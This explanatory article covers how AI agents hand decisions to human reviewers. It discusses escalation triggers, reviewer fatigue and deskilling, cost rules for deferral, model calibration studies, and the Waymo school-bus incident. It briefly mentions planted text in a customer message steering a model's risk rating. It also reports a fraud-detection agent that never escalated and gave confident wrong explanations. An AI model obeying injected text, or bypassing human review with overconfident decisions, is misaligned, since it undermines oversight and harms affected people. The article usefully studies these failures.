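# Handing decisions from AI agents to human reviewers: what is escalated, what the reviewer sees, and how reviewing erodes skill

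## How an AI agent hands a decision to a person

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model, the kind of program that runs a chatbot, chooses and carries out the steps of a task rather than just giving an answer. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* defines an agent as working in a loop: it makes a plan, takes a step, checks what happened and adjusts, until it completes the task or needs something from a person. Companies use agents to answer customers, process insurance claims and write code. They tend to reserve some decisions for people, such as large payments or deletions that nobody can undo. Escalation is when the agent passes such a decision to a person, called the reviewer, instead of making it.

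People in the industry usually call this keeping a "human in the loop". Vivek Haldar, who blogs about AI agents, calls the phrase a cop-out because it leaves open whether the person is approving the final result, the steps the agent took, its interpretation of the goal, or the evidence it relied on. The quality of the decision depends on such details, and on how people work with automatic machines, which psychologists were studying in cockpits and control rooms decades before language models existed.

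### A refund request from start to finish

Suppose a customer tells an online shop that a $400 coffee machine arrived broken. The shop's agent has the three components listed in OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*: a language model, tools (one searches the order database and another pays refunds), and written instructions, including the returns policy. The agent finds the order, checks the date against the policy and reaches the payment step.

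An agent stops and escalates a decision when it hits a trigger, which can be a rule, a score or an event. OpenAI's guide recommends escalating when an agent has failed too often, for instance when it still can't understand what a customer wants after several attempts, and before any action that is sensitive or hard to reverse, such as a large refund. Suppose a shop sets its limit for refunds without review at $200, after weighing the burden of interrupting a person against the loss from a wrong payment.

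Triggers can be much cruder than a dollar limit. Sample code in OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, a page of documentation for developers, holds an email for review if its subject line contains the word "refund", so an email headed "Your money back" would be sent without review. If a language model rates the risk instead, text planted in a customer's message could steer it into rating a request as harmless. For that reason, AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, lets fixed rules override the model's rating. Agents also stop without any rule requiring it. Anthropic describes an agent that finds a hotel charge above the nightly cap while filing travel receipts and pauses to ask whether it should fetch the company's expense policy.

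The reviewer receives an escalation packet: the question, the evidence, the options, any recommendation and the history. Some packets contain very little of this. The pending item in OpenAI's toolkit includes details such as the agent's name, the tool's name and the values the agent would pass to it. For the coffee machine, the reviewer would see, in effect, "support agent, issue refund, order 5512, $400". That line doesn't show whether the customer sent a photograph of the damage or has already reported three other broken appliances this year. AWS warns that showing only the proposed action makes review a formality. It recommends also showing the agent's reasoning, its data sources and the likely consequences, laid out so that the reviewer doesn't have to search raw logs.

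OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes how an agent pauses for a reviewer's decision. When the agent tries to issue a refund, for example, the software records an interruption instead of running the refund function, and returns the pending refund with a saved copy of the agent's state. Once the reviewer approves or rejects the refund, the same run continues from the saved copy, with or without paying the customer. The copy can stay in a database for a long time, so OpenAI advises developers to store a version marker with it, because the model, its instructions or its tools may change before the reviewer answers. The customer's situation may also change, and the saved copy will not reflect that.

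The handoff can fail if nobody answers, so AWS recommends passing an unanswered request to a second reviewer or defaulting to a safe action, typically blocking what the agent wanted to do. It can also fail if the reviewer tires of answering and chooses "always approve". This removes human oversight from an entire class of actions unless the permission is narrow, such as for one kind of refund below a set amount.

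### Approving, watching, or waiting for exceptions

The coffee-machine reviewer hears from the agent only occasionally. Other arrangements keep the person closer, and they tax attention and memory differently.

Under per-action approval, the agent stops before every step, or every step of a certain kind, and shows a person a permission prompt, which is a request to approve or refuse the proposed action. This puts little demand on the person's memory, because they have seen each earlier step, but they must read carefully every time. Approval fatigue is the decline in scrutiny as a person answers many similar requests. Anthropic acknowledges that users sometimes stop paying attention to its prompts, so its coding agent, Claude Code, offers a mode in which the user reviews and edits a whole plan at the start and can still step in later.

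A person can also let the agent run and watch it, interrupting when something looks wrong. Without prompts, the person has to decide when to look, and has to keep track of what the agent is doing to notice when it does something unexpected. Users move towards this arrangement as they gain experience. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, a news report on an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, describes experienced users who approve actions automatically and interrupt more often than newcomers do.

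The remaining option is to send the person only exceptions. The reviewer does other work between cases, so each case needs their attention only briefly. But this puts a heavy load on memory, because the reviewer arrives without context and has to reconstruct from the packet what led to the question. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) calls this person an approver, one of five roles alongside operator, collaborator, consultant and observer. The agent contacts an approver only when it meets an obstacle it cannot clear, needs a password or similar credential, or needs approval for a consequential action. Feng and colleagues worry that a disengaged approver will rubber-stamp requests, and that an agent may not reliably recognise which of its actions are consequential.

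*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces such scales to an old ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for operating undersea vehicles remotely. Feng and colleagues add the argument that the level is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is, so designers can require even a very capable agent to ask before every step. The shop with the coffee machine could have chosen any of these arrangements for the same agent.

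### Why the escalated cases are the hard ones

Suppose that 90 of every 100 refund requests are easy and 10 are hard, and that an experienced clerk gets 98% of the easy ones and 70% of the hard ones right. A clerk who handles every request is right about 95% of the time. If an agent takes over the easy requests and escalates the hard ones, the clerk is right only 70% of the time, with no change in skill. A manager who relied on the old figure would expect about one mistake in every 20 escalations, but there would be about six.

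In "learning to defer", the technique behind *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026), designers train a gate to send high-uncertainty cases to people and leave the rest to the machine. The same split occurs without a trained gate in call centres, where Outsource Accelerator reports that AI handles routine enquiries and employees get the toughest calls. A heavy caseload makes the reviewer's work harder still. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer* cites a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, against a typical load of 50.

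*On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that gives a rough idea of how far accuracy can fall. People with a background in law or administration judged whether a claim was consistent with a non-disclosure agreement. Five of them, working alone on two claims each, made one mistake in ten answers. The researchers then gave 43 participants only claims that a language model had got wrong, and warned them that it probably had. Their F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 100% is perfect, was 34.2%. Two claims per person is a thin baseline, and the model was small even for its time, but the gap is very large.

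Part of the participants' low score on the hard cases came from the answer key. One of the researchers rechecked 29 of these cases and changed the answer in 11, which raised the participants' score on them from 34.9% to 79.4%. The correction could only help the participants, since the researcher changed an answer only after agreeing with a participant's reasoning. Still, 11 doubtful answers out of 29 is a lot. Reviewers of escalated cases may often face questions on which competent people disagree, which would make even their accuracy difficult to measure.

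Escalation can still be worthwhile. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues calculated that the model and reviewers together would score 92.6% if claims were sorted perfectly between them, even if people scored only 34.2% on the hard claims. That is 13.9 points above the best result when people decided every claim with the model's help, and it would take about 14 hours of human time instead of 123. But the best gate they had caught only 30% of the model's errors, so the other 70% would not have reached a reviewer.

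### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

So the reviewer gets the hard cases, and may also be badly prepared for them. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic explanation in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a five-page paper about process plants, with examples from flight decks. She draws on other people's studies and reports no experiment of her own.

The argument begins with a designer who sees human operators as unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection, and the designer may have given little thought to supporting the person who does them.

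Automation leaves the operator to monitor the system and take over when it fails. Taking over needs skill, which fades with disuse. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting in a few smooth actions, while a beginner overshoots and makes the output swing around the target. Bainbridge argues that after a long period of monitoring, an experienced operator may have become a beginner again. The operator's knowledge of the plant also suffers. People recall information faster when they use it often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, so classroom instruction is a poor replacement for practice.

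The operator also needs to know the plant's current state. Operators who ran a process by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who must take over suddenly from an automatic system has no time to do this and acts on very little information.

The system calls the operator when something has already gone wrong. Abnormal conditions need unusual actions, so the operator should be more skilled and less busy than average at that point. Automation instead leaves the operator out of practice, and correcting clumsy first attempts adds to the workload.

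Monitoring is just as hard, because even a highly motivated person, Bainbridge notes, can keep effective visual attention for only about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Alarms help, but somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Keeping a log does not guarantee attention, since operators can write down numbers without taking them in. A deeper difficulty is that the company installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, yet asks the operator to judge whether it is doing the job well. Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful systems, which hardly ever need a person, may require the greatest investment in training operators.

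Uwe Friedrichsen, in *AI and the ironies of automation*, thinks nearly all of this carries over to the clerk with the refund. He expects experts who only oversee agents to decline to the level of beginners, and the next generation never to have done the work. He argues by analogy, though researchers have tested the loss of skill directly on pilots, endoscopists and programmers. The analogy is weaker when it comes to time pressure, because a paused refund can wait, unlike a car stopped in traffic, and Bainbridge concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not short of time.

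### Losing attention, losing the thread, losing the skill

In human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, situation awareness is knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. The out-of-the-loop problem is that people who have been watching a system rather than operating it are worse at detecting failures and slower to recover from them. SA Technologies, a human-factors firm, attributes this in its slides to difficulty keeping track of both the automation and the system it controls. One possible remedy is to automate less. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explores intermediate levels of automation, which keep the operator involved.

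Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite contradictory evidence, or to not look for such evidence. Even a rested, competent clerk can show this bias by reading "recommended: approve" and never opening the photograph of the coffee machine. Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of practice once a machine does the work.

A reviewer's attention, knowledge of the case and skill decline at different speeds. Attention can lapse within minutes, as Bainbridge's half-hour limit suggests. Knowledge of the case becomes outdated over hours. A reviewer who last saw a customer's dispute at nine in the morning does not know at four in the afternoon what the agent has since offered, tried or ruled out, and may need a while to catch up, as the control-room operators did. Skill fades over months, for example in a clerk who has not judged a disputed refund from scratch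 since the spring.

The distinction matters because each problem has a different remedy. A break restores attention, and a good escalation packet can restore much of the context, but skill comes back only with practice. A reviewer who is alert and has the full case history on screen can still be unable to tell a forged receipt from a real one.

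## Language models deciding whether to act or ask

An agent can stop at a $200 limit without using judgement. Many decisions have no such limit, so the agent has to judge whether its answer is good enough to act on. To do that well, it needs a reasonably accurate estimate of how likely it is to be right, and it has to weigh the harm a mistake would do against the time a person would spend helping.

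### When a review is worth its cost

Let p be the agent's chance of being right about a case, and h the reviewer's chance of being right about the same case. A wrong decision costs c_w, whoever makes it, and a review costs c_l, which is mostly the reviewer's time. If the agent acts alone, the expected cost is (1 − p) × c_w. If it escalates, the company pays for the review and still bears the reviewer's mistakes, so the expected cost is c_l + (1 − h) × c_w. Escalating is cheaper when

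c_l + (1 − h) × c_w < (1 − p) × c_w

which simplifies to

h − p > c_l / c_w

So escalating a decision is worthwhile only if the reviewer's error rate is lower than the agent's by more than the cost of a review divided by the cost of a mistake.

Suppose a wrong refund decision costs a shop $20 on average and a review costs $1, so c_l / c_w is 0.05. An agent that is 80% likely to be right loses an average of $4 per case by acting alone. If the clerk is right 90% of the time, escalating costs an average of $3, made up of $1 for the review and $2 for the clerk's mistakes, so the agent should escalate. If the clerk is right 82% of the time, escalating costs $4.60, so the agent should act alone even though the clerk is slightly more accurate.

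In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh (2026) derives the same rule for a small model that can pass its work to a larger but fallible one. Partway through a task, the cost of the remaining work also matters, and it favours handing over early. Waiting gives more evidence about whether the agent will succeed, but an agent can wait too long, as happened in some of the Alibaba customer service chats discussed below.

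Researchers often assume a perfect reviewer (h = 1), in which case the agent should escalate whenever p is below 1 − c_l / c_w, which is 95% in the refund example. A shop that used this threshold with the 82% clerk would lose 60 cents on every case like the one above. Reviewers become less accurate when the escalation packet is poor, as later experiments show, or when their skill has faded.

A reviewer's accuracy can even drop within a morning. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a mammography study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. That drop is more than twice the margin in the refund example. Mou and colleagues built a gate that tracks whether the reviewer's recent decisions proved right and adjusts how many cases it sends. In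 tests with simulated reviewers, it outperformed gates that ignore time. The gate depends on somebody checking the reviewer's decisions afterwards, which many companies may not do.

Escalating decisions to a weak reviewer can make overall accuracy worse than if the model had decided alone. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, tested this with a model that predicts whether the Columbia River will be warmer than 18°C on a given day. Water that warm can harm migrating salmon. Alone, the model was right on 92.7% of days. The researchers then escalated 44% of the days to a simulated reviewer. A reviewer who was right 95% of the time raised overall accuracy to 93.6%, but one who was right 90% of the time lowered it to 91.3%. To improve on the model, the reviewer had to be right more than about 93% of the time, which was the model's own accuracy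 on the escalated days.

The escalated days were no harder for the model than the rest. In this scenario, a missed warm day was as bad as 100 reviews, and a false alarm was as bad as three. With a perfect reviewer, a 1% chance of error was enough to justify checking a day the model labeled safe, while a day it labeled warm needed a 33% chance. When mistakes are much worse than reviews, reviewers may receive many cases the model already got right, which makes it tempting to stop checking.

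Whether a question is worth asking can also depend on how many others are waiting. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models many agents that share one person's attention, so that answering one agent leaves less time for the others.

### Eight models and five kinds of decision

The rule is simple, but there is no obvious reason a language model would follow it. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested what models do, using large sets of recorded human decisions. It asked each model to predict the outcome of a case, and then asked whether the model would implement its prediction or escalate to a person.

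In the demand forecasting task, the models predicted whether a guest would keep or cancel a hotel booking. In loan approval, they predicted whether a lender had accepted an application, given details such as the credit score and the amount. In content moderation, they predicted whether people had labelled a Wikipedia comment toxic, and in recommendation, they predicted which of two films a viewer would rate higher. A fifth task, which the researchers treated as a side check, used moral dilemmas in which a self-driving car must hit one group of people or another.

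The study's rule for when to escalate is based on a reviewer who is always right. That is reasonable for films, because viewers are the authority on their own taste, but less so for hotel bookings, because the manager who receives the escalation doesn't know whether the guest will cancel either.

The eight models came in four pairs, and all are well behind today's best. To separate a model's caution from its confidence, the researchers told it how accurate a simple prediction would be. For example, they told it that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. They varied this figure and plotted how often each model escalated at each level of accuracy, then fitted a straight line. The accuracy at which the line crosses 50% is the model's implicit threshold, below which it escalates more often than not.

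| Model | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% |

A threshold over 100% means the fitted line stays above 50% even for a prediction that is certain to be right. The straight line is a rough summary, because some models' escalation rates rose and fell as accuracy increased. Still, the differences between models' thresholds are far too large to be explained by the fit, and neither size nor maker predicts them. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, from the same company, have thresholds 38 points apart.

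None of these thresholds is wrong in itself, because nobody had yet told the models how to weigh the harm of a mistake against the burden of a review. But a company that switched models and changed nothing else could suddenly send its reviewers more cases than they can handle, or almost none.

On the moral dilemmas, the six models tested escalated 68% to 98% of cases, and the accuracy figure made little difference. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju consider this appropriate because such questions have no objectively correct answer. The models may simply be reacting to the subject matter.

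### Confidence and accuracy

A model can apply the right threshold and still escalate the wrong cases if it is poorly calibrated, meaning that its confidence doesn't match its accuracy. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) defines calibration to mean that predictions made with confidence p are correct with probability p, so about 80 of every 100 answers given with 80% confidence should be right.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred each model's confidence from how often it escalated when they didn't tell it how accurate its predictions were. If a model escalated 30% of loan cases without the accuracy figure, and had earlier escalated 30% when told that predictions were 90% accurate, they took its estimate of its own accuracy to be 90%. This assumes that removing the figure changes only the model's confidence.

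By this measure, models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. Their average self-estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while their actual accuracy was between 75% and 80%. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, with a self-estimate of 80% against an actual 78%, but it underestimated its accuracy by 38 points in one loan condition and overestimated it by 27 points in one toxicity condition. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest self-estimate, but it was also among the models that escalated most readily.

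The researchers then tried to correct the models' behaviour. They counted a mistake as four times as bad as a review, so the best threshold for acting without review was a 75% chance of being right. They measured how often each model made the better choice under this weighting. Qwen3.5-9B initially did so in 62.0% of cases. Its score rose only to 63.9% when it was told the weighting and was 61.9% when it could reason at length before answering, but it reached 78.8% with both changes. GPT-5-mini improved with either change and went from 64.7% to 87.1% with both. The runs with extended reasoning used only 50 scenarios per condition, so their exact figures are uncertain.

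Further training worked best. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that used the accuracy figure in the prompt to calculate the expected cost of a mistake, then compared it with the cost of a review. The retrained model chose the option with the lower expected cost almost every time, even on the film task, which the training did not include.

But the success depended on the prompt stating p. When the researchers removed the figure, the model invented one, usually between 75% and 85%, and did the arithmetic correctly with it. Its score fell to about 84% overall, and to between 48% and 68% when a mistake was weighted four times as heavily as a review. The training had taught the model how to use p but not how to estimate it, and agents at work are rarely given p.

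Agents that carry out longer tasks also misjudge how likely they are to succeed. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked agents to estimate their chance of success before, during and after a task. Some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded only 22% of the time. Estimates made before starting tended to separate successes from failures better than those made afterwards, although the agent knew less at that point. Estimates were best calibrated when the researchers told the agent to look for bugs in the work.

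*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents' stated confidence helps to rank cases, even though it is too high to treat as a probability. A company could therefore escalate the least confident tenth of cases, or use past results to correct the stated confidence. More reasoning does not seem to improve calibration much. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), it had almost no effect on agents' overconfidence about their scores, while giving them more information reduced it.

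Such corrections may fail on unfamiliar cases. In Yu and colleagues' tests on the Columbia River, escalating low-confidence predictions was the cheapest of the rules they compared. When they applied their Columbia model to ten other river stations, it was wrong on 34% to 83% of days, depending on the station, but the same rule sent only 8% to 36% of days for review.

The best current models ask more often than others, but many of their questions are poor. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users, who leave some requirements unsaid. On tasks that involved finding information, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, while every other model did so in 5% or fewer. Of the 609 questions the models asked in total, only 24% concerned something the user had left out. Another 53% concerned something the user had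 already stated, and the rest had nothing to do with any requirement. Both of these kinds of question take up the reviewer's time without improving the decision.

Training can also improve a model's judgment about when to ask. Scale AI's *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) gives coding agents tasks with missing or contradictory information that they can discover only as they work. Some agents never noticed the problem, and others noticed it but carried on anyway and made mistakes. Scale AI also trained a mid-sized model by rewarding it for asking well-aimed questions. The model got better at both asking and finishing the tasks, and the improvement carried over to a different kind of task.

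### Asking several judges

Another way to find doubtful cases is to collect several judgements and escalate when they conflict. Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, did this for content moderation by prompting one model, GPT-5.4-Nano, to act as five moderators. Each focused on a different concern: psychological harm, cultural context, community norms, free expression or the law. Each decided whether to keep or remove a comment and wrote a justification.

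Counting votes would have been a poor trigger for human review, because the five judges split three to two on 762 of 1,000 comments. Wawer and Chudziak therefore also compared the judges' justifications. They converted each justification into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how close the five lists were. The judges can agree or disagree on the decision, and their reasons can be similar or different, which gives four possible outcomes.

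The researchers were most interested in comments where the judges gave similar reasons but reached different decisions. In one example, a commenter complained that "these people" had lost touch with reality and were destroying what others had built. The judges all cited the reference to a group, the degrading language and the political context. Those focused on harm and community norms decided to remove the comment, while those focused on free expression and the law decided to keep it. Such a conflict may reflect different values, which more information about the comment would not settle.

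The test was whether the method could pick out comments that human annotators had disagreed on. Given one highly contested comment and one less contested one, it ranked the highly contested comment higher about 72% of the time, compared with 66% for vote counts, 61% for a single model's stated confidence, and 50% for guessing. This advantage depended on the five different perspectives and disappeared when all five judges had the same prompt.

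The gain is modest, and parts of the scheme look doubtful. The judges gave similar reasons but opposite decisions on only 127 comments. Escalating only those would miss about half of the roughly 250 most contested comments, even if all 127 were among them. The scheme also marks comments as suitable for automation when the judges agree for similar reasons, but human annotators disagreed more about these comments than about those on which the judges agreed for different reasons. One of these two groups had only 41 comments, so the difference may be due to chance.

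This kind of trigger also complicates the cost rule, because h has no clear meaning for a comment without an agreed right answer, as with the doubtful non-disclosure claims. Considerations such as accountability can still justify having a person decide, but greater accuracy may not.

### Keeping every plausible answer

An agent can also escalate when it cannot narrow its options down to one. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known early example, KnowNo, a system for robots built with language models that are now long out of date. Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. The language model lists possible actions, along with "an option not listed here", and gives each a confidence score. The robot acts if only one option is plausible and asks if more than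 one is.

Ren and colleagues decided which options count as plausible using conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets the cut-off from past cases with known answers. They collected 400 such cases and scored each one by subtracting the model's confidence in the correct option from 1, so a high score meant the model had low confidence in the correct option.

Suppose the designers want the robot to keep the correct option at least 85% of the time. In the basic version of the method, they sort the 400 scores from lowest to highest and take the 341st. If that score is 0.8, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.2. If its confidence were 0.55 for the plastic bowl and 0.35 for the metal one, it would keep both and ask which to use. If the confidences were 0.90 and 0.05, it would keep only the plastic bowl and use it without asking.

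The method works because a new case of the same kind is equally likely to rank anywhere among the old ones. The chance that its score is no higher than the 341st lowest of the 400 old scores is therefore at least 341 in 401, or just over 85%. This holds even if the model's confidence is badly calibrated, although a worse model will keep more options and ask more questions.

In a test with a real robot in an office kitchen, KnowNo asked for help in 67% of trials and chose an acceptable plan in 87%, compared with 62% when the robot never asked. A similar method without the conformal step needed help in 81% of trials to do equally well. With GPT-3.5 as the language model, KnowNo still met its target but would have asked for help 86% of the time.

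The guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the old ones and the person always chooses correctly from the options. The second condition again assumes a perfect reviewer. Ren and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that later work should model human error.

Later robot research has mostly worked on other parts of the problem. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the language model to account for the conformal step, so that fewer options remain and the robot asks for help less often. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies the idea to models that control a robot's movements directly. It sets the threshold by running whole tasks and checking whether they succeed, because one uncertain movement can ruin the rest of the task.

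Conformal prediction can also catch errors that disagreement triggers miss because every judge is wrong in the same way. In *From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), three different language models debated multiple-choice questions over four rounds. By the end, they unanimously chose a wrong answer on 586 of 4,158 questions. In most of those cases, they had disagreed at the start and the debate led them to the same mistake.

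Wang and colleagues combined the models' final probabilities and used conformal prediction to select a set of plausible answers, with a 95% target for including the correct one. When the models unanimously chose a wrong answer, the set contained more than one option 81.9% of the time, so the question would have gone to a person. So would 31.9% of the questions the models unanimously answered correctly. A much simpler rule, escalating whenever the top answer's probability was below 95%, would have sent a person 79.4% of the mistakes and 26.8% of the correct answers.

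So the conformal method was hardly better at choosing which cases to escalate. It adds the statistical guarantee and a shortlist for the reviewer, though on law questions the shortlist contained an average of 6.9 of the ten options. The guarantee is also an average over all cases, so the method can do worse on some subjects. In mathematics, where the models were usually right, it flagged only 11% of the unanimous mistakes.

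### A fraud investigator that never escalated

*Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (Sharma, 2026) gives reviewers a reason to be cautious about taking an agent's careful explanation as a sign of a careful decision. The study used simulated mobile payments and a conventional classifier that gives each payment a fraud score between 0 and 1. Sharma selected 60 payments with scores between 0.2 and 0.8, half of them fraudulent, and passed them to an agent running on Llama 3.3 70B.

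The agent could look up the payment, the classifier's score and the reasons for it, the accounts involved, and similar past cases. It then had to answer "fraud", "not fraud" or "escalate", and explain why. It was right in 39 cases. A rule that called a payment fraudulent whenever its score was at least 0.5 would have been right in 43.

The agent overrode the classifier eight times, and in six of those cases the classifier had been right. In one of the six, someone withdrew about 411,567 units of currency through an account that had received money from nine different senders. The classifier gave a fraud score of 0.677. The agent called this score the strongest evidence and noted that the nine senders could be suspicious, but it wrongly concluded "not fraud" because the payment looked more like a past legitimate payment than a past fraudulent one. The agent gave similarly coherent explanations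 for the other five errors.

The agent did not escalate any of the 60 cases, so Sharma wrote a simple rule that sends a case to a person when the agent contradicts the classifier and the classifier's score is at most 0.35 or at least 0.65. The rule escalated two cases, and the agent was wrong in both. It missed the agent's other 19 errors.

Sixty cases provide very little evidence about such a rule. Sharma devised it after looking at those cases, so it was bound to fit them. Even without that problem, a rule that was right only half the time would have a one in four chance of getting two out of two. The comparison between agent and classifier is also uncertain because it depends on just eight disagreements. If each had been a coin toss, a split at least as uneven as six to two, in either direction, would occur about 29% of the time.

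The results also depend on the mix of cases. Half of Sharma's sample was fraudulent, but only 184 of the 103,165 payments that a basic version of the classifier scored in the middle range were. The agent reversed eight decisions, all from "fraud" to "not fraud", on six of the 30 fraudulent payments and two of the 30 legitimate ones. If those rates held in the full stream, nearly all the reversals would be on legitimate payments and therefore correct, but the agent would still clear a fifth of the fraudulent ones. The escalation rule might look worse in the full stream, because a false-alarm rate too low to show up in a sample of 30 legitimate payments would still overload the reviewers' queue.

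## Waymo's remote assistants and the Austin school bus

An agent can ask for help at a sensible moment and still do the wrong thing if the person it asks answers wrongly. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a driverless taxi in Austin, Texas, owned by Alphabet's self-driving car company, Waymo, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The taxi's software asked a person whether the bus's signals were active, the person answered "No", and the taxi drove past the bus. It hit nobody. Federal investigators have published the exact question and the order of events.

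### How a Waymo car asks for help

Waymo's software drives the car. When it meets something ambiguous, it can send a question to a person in an operations centre, whom Waymo calls a remote assistant. According to Waymo's blog post *Advice, not control* (2026), assistants answer specific requests from the software, which can use or reject their advice. Assistants do not watch cars continuously.

Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, described the procedure more fully in a letter to US Senator Edward Markey in February 2026. Markey had asked seven companies about their remote workers, and his office published the replies in a single file, which opens with a driverless-truck company's reply, Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026). According to McNamara's letter, the software sends a request in any ambiguous situation where more context might help, even if it could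 confidently proceed without it. The request goes to an available assistant certified for that type of question. The assistant looks at the scene and enters an answer, on average within "a matter of seconds" of the request, then returns to a pool to wait for another car's request. The software keeps control throughout and usually resolves the question itself before any answer arrives.

The requests range from simple checks, such as whether the car is empty or clean, to much harder tasks, such as suggesting a path around an obstacle. A more senior team in the United States deals with collisions and the police.

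Assistants can see far more than the clerk who gets a one-line refund request. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes a 3D picture of what the car perceives around it and live video from its exterior cameras, which assistants can rewind to see what just happened. In Waymo's example, a car reaches a construction site with oddly arranged cones and sends the assistant a question about which lane they are meant to close. The assistant can answer, tell the car to use a particular lane or, in the most complex cases, propose a path.

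The assistant has to decide whether to rewind, however. Waymo scores assistants on handling time, which rewards a quick answer, but it also scores them on correctness and withdraws an assistant's certificate immediately after a mistake, until the assistant has retrained.

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. About half worked in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest in the Philippines. The median one-way delay between car and assistant was about 150 milliseconds for the American centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. Both delays are much shorter than the seconds an assistant takes to look and reply.

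Waymo treats the frequency of requests as a trade secret, but its staffing figures show the most help people could give. Seventy assistants on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week. Across Waymo's 400,000 weekly rides, that is about 1.8 minutes per ride, including idle time and time spent on collisions, so no assistant is watching for most of a typical ride. The ratio may have changed since. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts what appears to be the whole fleet at 4,488 cars by the end of November.

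This arrangement spares assistants the long, uneventful watching that Bainbridge warned about. But it makes it harder to step in suddenly, because an assistant has only a few seconds to understand a street they were not watching.

### East Oltorf Street, 7:55 a.m.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, gave a preliminary account of the incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The account draws on video evidence.

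The bus had stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street, an undivided road with two through-lanes in each direction. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms, the hinged signs on the driver's side, were extended. Texas law requires drivers in this situation to stop and stay stopped. The morning was clear and the road was dry.

The Waymo car, with nobody in it, was approaching the bus from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it. The Waymo car's software sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car then passed on the Waymo car's side of the road. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. A car behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them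 with human drivers.

The NTSB has not said what the assistant saw, how long they looked, or why the answer was wrong. The assistant may have misread a clear picture, seen a poor one, or misunderstood the question. It is also unclear why the software asked. Shepardson (2026) wrote in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* that the passing cars prompted the question, but the NTSB gives only the order of events.

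The headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) overstates the agency's findings, since the article itself explains that the NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

### A yes-or-no question to someone who was not watching

The prompt combines two questions, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active. A "No" could mean that the vehicle is another kind of bus or that it is a school bus with its signals off. The prompt is also worded as a yes-or-no question. The NTSB has not published the choices on the assistant's screen, so it is unclear whether an unsure assistant could answer "I can't tell" or had to guess.

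The assistant also started with less context than a driver would have had. A driver approaching the bus might have seen it pull up and extend its stop arms, but an assistant who joins from the pool sees only the current scene unless they rewind. By the time this assistant answered, four cars had driven past the bus, which misleadingly suggested that cars did not have to stop for it. It is not known whether the passing cars influenced the assistant.

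Most important, the car had already stopped safely and could have stayed there until the bus moved off. A wrong "Yes" would have caused a short delay, while the wrong "No" sent the car past children who were boarding a bus. An answer reliable enough to keep a car waiting may therefore be far too unreliable to set it moving.

Some invented numbers show how large the difference can be. Suppose that when a car stops like this and asks, the signals are active 90% of the time, and that assistants answer correctly 99% of the time. In 1,000 such stops, the signals are active in 900, and assistants wrongly answer "No" in 9 of those. The signals are off in the other 100, and assistants correctly answer "No" in 99. So 9 of the 108 "No" answers are wrong, or about 8%.

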